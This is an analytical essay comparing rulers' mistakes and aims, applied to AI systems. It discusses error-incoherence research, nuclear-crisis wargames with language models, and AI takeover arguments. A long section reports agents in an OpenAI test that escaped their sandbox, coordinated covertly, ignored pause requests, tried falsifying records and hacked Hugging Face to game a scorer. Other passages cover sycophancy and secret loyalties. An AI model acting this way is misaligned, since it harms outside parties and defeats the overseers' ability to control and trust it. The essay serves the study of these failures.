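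But a tyrant who makes fewer mistakes should last longer. Suppose a skilled tyrant does 10 units of deliberate harm a year and has a 5% chance of falling each year. He rules for 20 years on average and does 200 units of harm. An unskilled tyrant does the same deliberate harm plus 15 units by accident, but has a 20% chance of falling each year, so he rules for five years on average and does 125 units. He would do more harm overall than the skilled tyrant only if his accidents did more than 30 units a year. These totals assume that a harmless government follows. If every tyrant's successor is just as cruel, how long each one lasts doesn't matter, and the country is better off with skilled tyrants because they do less accidental harm.

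The answer therefore depends on how much of the harm is accidental and on who comes next. A famine on the scale of China's can easily outweigh many years of ordinary repression. But if a ruler's main purpose is extermination, it is hard to imagine blunders so harmful that a more competent ruler with the same purpose would be preferable.

### When more competence helps

Greater competence usually helps when a ruler's aims overlap with the public's, and they can overlap even if the ruler is unkind. A greedy king wants his peasants alive because they pay taxes, so accurate news of a crop failure may lead him to send grain. If he wants to clear the land for sheep, he may respond to the same news by letting the peasants starve instead of evicting them.

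Competence also helps when nobody wants the harm, as with an accidental war or an epidemic that kills the ruler's supporters along with everyone else. Even bitter enemies may then want each other to be competent at preventing it, though they would not want each other to have better weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963 because each was safer if the other could quickly check what was going on.

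Competence may not help if it only makes rivals better at fighting each other. If both sides improve equally, neither is more likely to win. They may fight less often because they have more to lose, as Fearon's model implies, but any war that starts will be worse. Suppose the chance of war falls from 2% to 1% a year, while expected deaths per war rise from one million to three million. The average toll then rises from 20,000 to 30,000 deaths a year. More credible commitments can also make conflict worse if they tempt more people to make threats.

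So it matters which abilities a ruler gains. Some abilities, such as recognising a false alarm, counting the harvest honestly, spotting an epidemic early or keeping track of enriched uranium, mostly prevent losses that he and his opponents would share. Others, such as deceiving opponents, finding dissidents and planning invasions, mostly help him win contests. One rough test is whether his opponents would be glad for him to have the ability.

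Many abilities can either reduce harm or increase it. Accurate grain records would help a kind government feed a village, but they would also help a ruthless one find and seize the last sack of wheat. Knowing an enemy's true strength can lead a ruler to offer a fair settlement, or to attack because he knows he can win. The test has to consider what the particular ruler would do with the ability.

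Still, the distinction suggests that when nobody can remove a ruler, it could help to give him accurate information about what is happening in the country. The struggle for power selects for people who are good at contests much more than for people who understand farming or epidemics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were often remarkably capable at gaining power. Mao outmanoeuvred his rivals in the party for decades, yet his officials sent him absurd harvest figures. Accurate figures, if he had believed them, might have saved millions of people while adding little to his skill at defeating opponents. They might also have kept him stronger, since the famine weakened his authority within the party for several years.

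## Errors and aims in AI systems and their developers

Researchers can test an AI model on the same task many times, which they can't do with a political ruler. If the model fails the same way each time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, whereas if its failures are all different, it is probably making mistakes.

Many people who worry about advanced AI imagine a system that skilfully pursues one wrong goal. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) thought that AI systems might instead fail as humans do, through inconsistent behaviour and objectives that change over time. He argued that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and yet are often "a hot mess". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), a study he co-wrote, made this idea measurable.

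### Measuring inconsistency

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

If a model's bias² is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its total error is 0.4 and its error-incoherence is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A better model with a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 would have a quarter of the error but a higher error-incoherence, 0.9.

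The measure is easiest to understand for a single pass-or-fail test. Suppose a model passes 75% of the time. Its average score is 0.25 below perfect, so its bias² is 0.0625. Its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and its error-incoherence is 0.75. On a test like this, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. It is high when the model could have succeeded on another attempt, and zero when the model fails every time.

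Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), a test of fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and a set of safety questions, such as how a model regards its own survival. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

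On every task, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because harder questions take longer, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation. When Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

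They did not test why this happens, but they suggest that small deviations build up unless something corrects them. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step and never recovers, its chance of having gone astray is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. In the first example, averaging three independent attempts would cut the variance from 0.3 to 0.1 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. But a system can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

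The effect of a model's size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent than smaller models' errors, and perhaps less consistent, though the trend was noisy. Among the imitation optimisers, bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the larger models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

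### Would AI failures look like industrial accidents?

In a summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues say their results are some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

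*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a response published online soon afterwards, argues that this technical sense of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A rock would count as highly coherent, and so would a broken model that always gave the same answer. The response also disputes the emphasis on size. In another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors in four of the five groups of questions. The response adds that the small imitation optimisers missed the target because they lacked ability, which is no evidence that they had a different aim.

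One member of the research team agreed with some of this in a reply, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they measured. The team then revised its summary to use the term "error-incoherence". It still maintains that longer tasks produce less consistent errors, and that a model whose wrong goal changes between attempts is less dangerous than one whose wrong goal stays the same. Both claims are reasonable, but they give little support to the idea that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents.

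Bias does not correspond to the values gap, or variance to the competence gap, because bias includes consistent mistakes as well as wrong aims. In the flooded town, the kind ruler with the wrong map would send people down the same wrong road every time, so his error-incoherence would be zero even though he wanted to save everybody. A murderous ruler whose soldiers sometimes fell asleep would get varied results, although his aim never changed.

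Variation can also be part of a good strategy. A skilled player of Chicken would drive straight in some games and swerve in others. An AI that strongly pursues a goal may try a different method on each attempt, so its actions vary while its goal stays the same.

The most common failures may not be the most harmful ones. Suppose an AI system fails 1,000 times. In 990 cases it blunders and does 1 unit of harm each time, and in the other 10 it skilfully pursues a bad goal and does 1,000 units each time. Those 10 failures do 91% of the harm. Thirty answers to a question would often miss a failure that rare, and would also miss a system that behaved well in tests but badly when it had a chance of getting away with it.

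Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. If a developer rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate. They think their own tasks were mostly free of this problem. They also could not measure bias on open-ended safety questions, which had no single right answer to compare with.

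Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on the much more capable models of 2026. But that summer many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, failed in a way the experiments had not covered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they gained both and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

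METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

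#### What the agents were after

METR found that the agents could already produce the correct answer, or flag, for any task without solving it, having worked out how within hours of setting up the message board. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into accepting the flags. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August account still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack.

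The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days attacking another company, which, as OpenAI notes, did not raise their scores.

(To say that an agent believed or wanted something here means that it wrote this down in its reasoning and acted accordingly. Whether it has beliefs and desires in any richer sense doesn't matter for this purpose.)

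METR reports that the agents' instructions made clear they should use only the specified flaw, and that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not explain the attack. Agents joined because the information might be useful and because they were inclined to help other agents. At least one declined.

The agents therefore had a bad aim, which was to pass the test by any means, and a false belief about the scorer. Correcting either one would probably have prevented the harm to Hugging Face.

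| | Wrong about the scorer | Right about the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will pass by any means | They attack Hugging Face | They submit the flags and probably don't attack |
| Agents will use only permitted means | They report that they are stuck | They report that they are stuck |

Under the definitions used for rulers, which correct beliefs first, nearly all of the harm to Hugging Face counts toward the competence gap. That is less reassuring than it may seem, because if OpenAI had used the scorer that the paper describes, the agents would have been right about it and the attack might have served their aims well. Their mistake also helped to expose their aim, as some rulers' blunders have. Better-informed agents would have cheated quietly. OpenAI would then have had a false picture of what its model could do, and might not have known that it cheated on this scale.

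#### A hot mess with a common goal

The agents also interfered with each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and crashed their own machines, which are the kinds of blunders Hägele and colleagues would expect. Yet the failure as a whole did not look like an accident, because hundreds of agents kept working towards the same end for days.

The measure of inconsistency can be high or low for this incident, depending on which agents we count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Error-incoherence is then 96.5% if we treat staying out of the attack as passing a test, which suggests a rare accident. But METR also examined 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them joined, which puts error-incoherence below 10% and suggests a settled tendency. The formula is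 meant for repeated attempts at one task, so it fits imperfectly here, where the agents had different tasks and influenced one another. Still, the comparison shows how a consistent tendency can look random if few agents get the chance to act on it.

Communication also matters because it can spread mistakes. Independent mistakes by many agents partly cancel out, which is why averaging works. On the message board, however, one agent could pass its false belief about the scorer to the next, so hundreds made the same mistake.

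#### How far to trust the transcripts

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's aims, so much depends on the agents' written reasoning, which appears candid. Many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts show them testing this on a small scale, but they seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, adds in a summary with the same title as METR's that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

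However, the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the agent's point of view. Because copies of the model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had deliberately slanted its analysis. The finding about the scorer is fairly secure because it fits what the agents did as well as what they wrote. The finding that they rarely meant to deceive people deserves more caution.

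### OpenAI's mistakes

An AI developer is also a powerful actor, because outsiders can't readily stop what it does on its own computers. Some of its errors give its models aims it didn't intend. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to an internal model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI wanted a model that solved problems honestly, so the agents' willingness to cheat counts both as part of their values and as a mistake by OpenAI.

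The test encouraged cheating. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. An honest agent would have had to give up on these, but OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI also had several warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report.

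| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using a message board and moving through the network; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared system, and shut it down |
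| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected unusual activity and traced it to the attack |

The advice on 27 June is the hardest to defend. Suppose stopping a test needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and letting it run does 100 if the agents then break into another company. Staff should stop the test if the chance of a break-in is above about 1%. Even a company that gave outsiders' losses a tenth of their proper weight should stop it if the chance is above about 9%. The agents were already moving through OpenAI's own network, so staff would have needed a good deal of confidence to put the chance below either figure. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

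The failure looks a lot like Israel's before October 2023, since the organisation had the facts but did not combine them. The people in charge of the response in early July did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although colleagues had seen one in May and again in June. Fear need not have played any part, because a large company can lose track of a warning when one team sees it and another has to act on it.

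OpenAI was also slow to learn what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some compromised credentials and learned they had already been cancelled.

### OpenAI's priorities

Some of what went wrong followed from how OpenAI had chosen to train the internal model. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI described the model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI had also trained it to collaborate with other agents. These traits are useful in an honest worker, but here they helped a large group of agents keep cheating for days.

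OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products. It had a good reason to remove the ones that stop a model from attempting attacks, because it wanted to find the most harmful things the model could do. But that doesn't explain why it had no separate system to watch the agents and alert staff. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have recognised the incident as unsafe, so it had suitable guardrails but didn't use them in its own research.

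OpenAI's reaction to the attack is some evidence of whether it had misjudged the danger or accepted it. It locked away the internal model, delayed training runs, and promised to use much more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning. This suggests it would have acted differently if it had foreseen the attack. But by then the attack was public and had harmed another company, so OpenAI also had its reputation to protect.

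OpenAI's behaviour before anyone outside knew is more informative. On 5 July it learned that agents had taken over one of its systems. It closed the gaps it had found, told the software's maker about the flaw, and restarted the tests two days later. These fixes show that it was not indifferent to security, but a company that put caution first would probably have waited to find out what the agents had been trying to do. OpenAI probably underestimated the danger, and its wish to keep the tests going made that low estimate easier to accept.

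Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI itself. METR's agreement excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. A company has reason to describe a risk it knew about as a signal it missed, because people forgive mistakes more readily than bad priorities. OpenAI was still more forthcoming than most of the rulers discussed so far, since it published its own embarrassing timeline within six weeks.

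### Other companies' incidents

Other developers besides OpenAI also lost track of their agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said afterwards that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder, citing METR, writes that Anthropic had reported agents escaping from their closed test environments to cheat on tasks.

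A model that hacks a real system during a test doesn't necessarily have bad aims. If it was told to attack a practice target and mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, better information would stop it. OpenAI's agents don't have this excuse, because some of them wrote that Hugging Face was probably outside their task and carried on. A developer could prevent the first kind of failure by setting up the test more carefully, but preventing the second requires changing what the model is willing to do.

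We can't infer from these cases how often AI agents fail through bad aims or through mistakes. Companies find some incidents by chance and may never notice others, and an agent that breaks into another company is much more likely to make the news than one that cheats quietly. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in tests, so cheating is not limited to one OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log every such case and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with outside researchers, to find out what drove the agents and how training produced it. Researchers would then have a record of failures that includes the ones that did little harm, which historians of famine and war have rarely had.

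## Whether AI advice or AI rule would prevent rulers' mistakes

OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into another company, but they did so because they had misunderstood their own test. Davidson expects that an AI system able to seize power would be too smart to make such damaging mistakes, and so would be a safer ruler than a human in this respect.

### From seizing power to using it well

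The ability an AI system would need to seize power depends on how hard people make it. A system that had to outwit every government on its own would need extraordinary ability. It might need much less if officials trying to save money had already put it in charge of the power grid and the army's communications. Many agents working together can also make up for limited ability. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared what they had learned, along with one false belief.

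A successful takeover is also evidence that the AI system behind it was rash. Suppose 100 rash systems each attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success, while two careful ones wait until their chance is 90%. On average the rash systems would succeed 5 times and the careful ones 1.8 times, so a successful takeover would be nearly three times as likely to come from a rash system. In practice, people would probably become more alert after the first few failures, leaving fewer openings for the rest. Even so, a system that ruled the world might have gained power through a gamble that a more sensible system would have refused.

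Skill at seizing power may also fail to carry over to other problems, because some problems are much easier to practise than others. An AI system that tries to break into a computer finds out within seconds whether it has worked, and its developers can train it on millions of attempts. A negotiator rarely learns what the other side would have accepted, and there is no set of known correct answers to check moral reasoning against. Davidson's summary also mentions acausal trade, a proposed kind of cooperation between actors who can't communicate, in which each helps the other because it expects the other to reason the same way. Neither actor would find out whether the other had done its part, so practice wouldn't help.

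Davidson could reply that human rulers get no feedback on these problems either. A system that reasons much better than people might make progress by argument alone, as mathematicians do, and could put off any decision it didn't understand. This seems right for a system that already ruled unopposed and had plenty of time. But during the takeover it would have rivals who might commit themselves first, and Clifton's reasons why capable systems could still come into conflict would apply.

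Much better judgement could still leave a large risk of catastrophic mistakes. Suppose the ruler of the world faces 50 irreversible decisions. A human with a 90% chance of getting each one right is almost certain to make at least one mistake. An AI system with a 99% chance of getting each one right still has about a 40% chance of making at least one. The AI system's lower risk supports Davidson's comparison, but it is still far from avoiding such errors altogether.

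Whether fewer mistakes would make people safer depends on the AI system's aims. In the flooded town, an accurate map saved 60 lives under the kind ruler but led to 20 more deaths under the murderous one. If we don't know which ruler we will get, the map saves lives on average only if the chance of a kind one is above 25%. Davidson thinks an AI ruler's aims would probably be fairly good. But he also says that an AI takeover would suggest the developers had failed to align the system, perhaps completely, so his point about competence depends on his argument about values.

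### A human ruler with a superhuman adviser

Davidson concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do as well. This weakens his point a good deal, because the human in his comparison takes over with AI's help and so already has a very capable adviser. Any difference in competence would depend on whether that human listened to it.

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, Seth Herd and a pseudonymous writer, cousin_it, debated what a ruler would do with sole control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human. They still disagreed after a month of exchanging drafts. Herd is guardedly optimistic because he thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that competition for power tends to make rulers worse. He argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could learn the truth by asking,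 and he expects such a ruler to become a better person over time. He puts the chance that a truly horrible person gains this control at 1–10%, and would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence that simply obeys.

This case includes the historical claim that incompetence, ignorance and greed caused most of the suffering under dictators. A party boss in Ryazan fooled Khrushchev about meat production. Mao ordered a campaign against sparrows because they ate grain, but sparrows also ate the insects that destroyed crops. A loyal superintelligence would have caught both mistakes. It might also reduce the harm from greed, since a ruler whose machines could produce almost anything would give up very little by making his subjects rich.

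The great famines fit this argument only partly. Stalin kept taking grain after he learned people were starving, because he wanted it for other things. A superintelligence might have found him a way to build factories without starving anyone, so it could have helped even where he was not mistaken about the facts. But he would have had to care enough about the peasants to ask for such a plan.

King Leopold II of Belgium is a harder case for the optimist. His agents used forced labour and terror to extract rubber from the Congo, and better information about rubber would not have made him treat the Congolese better. Cousin_it points out that Leopold treated Belgians well, and concludes that abuse depends mostly on how much power a ruler has over his victims. An optimist can answer that Leopold wanted money, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without exploiting anyone. Cousin_it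 replies that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and this did not protect them. A ruler who has no reason to exploit his subjects because he needs nothing from them may also have no reason to keep them alive.

If the adviser works perfectly, the outcome depends entirely on the ruler's aims. Herd finds this reassuring because he thinks most people's aims are good enough. Cousin_it thinks history shows they can't be very good, citing how much easily preventable homelessness rich countries tolerate. Herd answers that even 1% of a vastly larger economy would give people more than they have ever had. That may be true, but people would get the 1% only if the ruler chose to share it.

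### Asking, believing and heeding

Advice prevents a mistake only if the ruler asks for it, believes it and acts on it. If he does each of these 80% of the time, he does all three only about half the time.

One reader doubts that a comfortable ruler would ask an AI system for advice. People often examine their lives only when something is wrong, and a superintelligence could keep a ruler pleasantly distracted forever. The reader imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulties only when he requests them. Herd replies that the ruler need not improve himself, because he can just tell the AI system to make people's lives better. This is a good answer if the ruler knows whose lives count, but a slaveholder who gave that order might not have meant to include his slaves.

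A ruler may not trust a capable AI adviser. An AI adviser has no career to pursue under the next ruler, so it lacks the motive for betrayal that Egorov and Sonin's ruler fears in able people. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler who suspected that his adviser served the company that built it would again have reason to fear an able adviser, and might prefer a weaker system that he thought he could control.

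Cousin_it thinks rulers would not accept an honest adviser because they have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. That demand shows that a government wants obedience, which is different from flattery. A general can want soldiers who never refuse an order and also want scouts who never lie. Jacquelyn Schneider gives a better reason to expect flattery in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*. Autocrats distrust their officers, so they may replace some of them with AI agents designed to defer to the regime, and she expects these agents to support whatever policy the ruler already favours. Schneider directs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, so this is an informed guess, but she offers no data for it.

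An AI adviser persuasive enough to correct a ruler's mistakes could also change his aims. Herd expects most rulers to end up, after long reflection, with something like a libertarian concern for everybody's welfare. The same reader objects that an AI system could just as easily lead a ruler towards Confucianism, Scientology or an ideology of its own. The ruler's final aims would then come partly from the AI's developer or from accidents of training.

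Rivals would have advisers too. Cousin_it expects competition between several rulers to favour those who spend least on ordinary people. But advice could make war less likely. If both rulers relied on the same honest system and the same facts, they would get the same estimate of who would win, and in Fearon's model this would leave room for a deal even if the estimate were wrong. Advisers that flattered their own rulers by overstating their chances would undo this, because the two estimates would differ again.

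### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

It is easier to test how today's models behave as leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with a model leading each of two invented nuclear powers. On every turn, each model predicted what the other would do, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

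Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into it. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game against the other two models when there was no deadline, but when there was one it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. No scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

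The 95% figure is a share of games. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which is easy to misread as a share of choices. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one.

The games also encouraged aggression. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model could win by a nuclear knockout. Much of what looks like terrible judgement may therefore be models pursuing the aims they were given, and Payne himself calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

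AI Frontiers mainly objects that no leader would hand over the most important decision of his life, or follow an AI system's advice against his own judgement. Its greater concerns are arms races, miscalculation, and gliding missiles that could cut the time to decide how to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The objection is persuasive about delegation, but Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that AI already affects decisions about going to war indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. For example, a president who would never delegate the decision may still read an intelligence summary written by AI.

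#### The same question, different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single recommendations instead of running whole games. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

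No one knows the right answers to these questions, so Jensen and colleagues could not count errors directly. Inconsistency is still evidence of error, because if a model gives two different recommendations on the same facts, one must be worse by any fixed set of aims, unless the options are equally good. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, but even a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time.

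A ruler who wants a war could exploit even this much variation. If the adviser opposes the war 85% of the time, a ruler who asks ten times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one answer in favor.

Models' advice also varies with the country they are advising and the language of the question. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be sensible, since a weak state may have fewer alternatives. A recommendation that depends on language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical history of a dispute between two invented countries and changed only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly about launching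 nuclear weapons, but took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

#### Models and human experts

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers changed with the scenario. Payne adds that the models did not respond sensibly to differences between opponents.

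This is weak evidence about current advisers. The models were already old when Payne ran his games, and stronger ones have come out since then. The models were more aggressive than the experts, but that doesn't show they were wrong. The experts knew they were playing a game, and nobody can check what would have happened if a real government had followed their advice.

### Forecasting

Predictions test competence better than choices do, because we can check them without knowing what the forecaster wants. In Payne's games without deadlines, the models mostly predicted each other quite well. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. But the models made some of their worst forecasts on the turns that mattered most. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a purely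 conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

(Payne also counts as a failure a game in which Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and got all-out war. There GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final warning, so the forecast was better than it looks.)

A good average score can hide such failures, just as the officer who ignored every warning was right 199 times out of 200.

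Public contests compare AI forecasts with human ones on real events. In October 2025 the organisers of ForecastBench still ranked the best human forecasters ahead of the best language models, but expected the models to match them in about a year. A model that did so would be very useful to a ruler who wanted to know whether a harvest would fail. It would be less proven at predicting what would happen if he invaded his neighbour, because nobody can score a forecast about the choice he didn't make.

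### Flattery and misplaced trust

An accurate adviser can still do harm if it tells people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had given new weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had not intended to train a flatterer, but the ratings rewarded the model for winning users' approval, much as Nero's audiences tried to win his.

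Flattery is harmful because it makes an adviser's agreement worthless as evidence. Suppose a ruler is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an honest adviser is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. If the adviser simply agrees with whatever the ruler says, the chance is still 70%, but the ruler may act as though it were 95%. A confident leader who follows advice only when it matches his own view, as AI Frontiers expects leaders to do, would make the same decisions as he would without advice, but feel surer of them.

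Leaders may also trust a machine too much when it offers them a way out of a crisis. Schneider describes a wargame in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyberweapon for attacking the enemy's nuclear command system. Players tended to ignore the caveat in the instructions that its effects were uncertain, and those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most willing to use it. A president new to the job might treat an optimistic AI forecast the same way, though this is only an analogy, because the weapon was not an AI adviser. Erskine and Miller worry that people will mistake fluent answers for careful judgement, which would add to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces.

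Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects trust in AI to change over time. People tend to expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later they may expect too little, even after it has improved. If he is right, warnings about over-reliance and complaints that officials ignore good systems could both be correct, at different times. He also says that militaries have barely begun to use AI in nuclear systems, so there is too little evidence to say whether it makes war more or less likely.

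### What to measure before relying on AI

Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly, changing the order of the options, varying the countries, testing related subjects separately, and checking whether a fixed list of options leaves out answers the model would otherwise give. Payne's results suggest adding deadlines to these tests. A model could pass all of them and still give bad advice, because they measure only whether its advice is stable.

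Researchers could test whether AI advice improves decisions by randomly giving some officials an AI adviser and others none, then comparing their decisions on problems whose answers will become known, such as the size of a harvest or the outcome of an election. The officials should sometimes begin with a strong opinion, since rulers usually do. To test for flattery, researchers could describe the same situation to the adviser twice, once from an official who wants to attack and once from one who doesn't, and compare its estimates of the odds, which should be the same.

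Rare disasters are much harder to test for. If a system makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about three million trials without a serious mistake, and the trials would have to closely resemble real crises. A system with a secret loyalty could also pass them all if it recognised that they were tests. No trial can supply the right answer on moral questions or irreversible commitments. On these, a ruler would have to judge the adviser's arguments himself, or let people who disagree with him judge them too.
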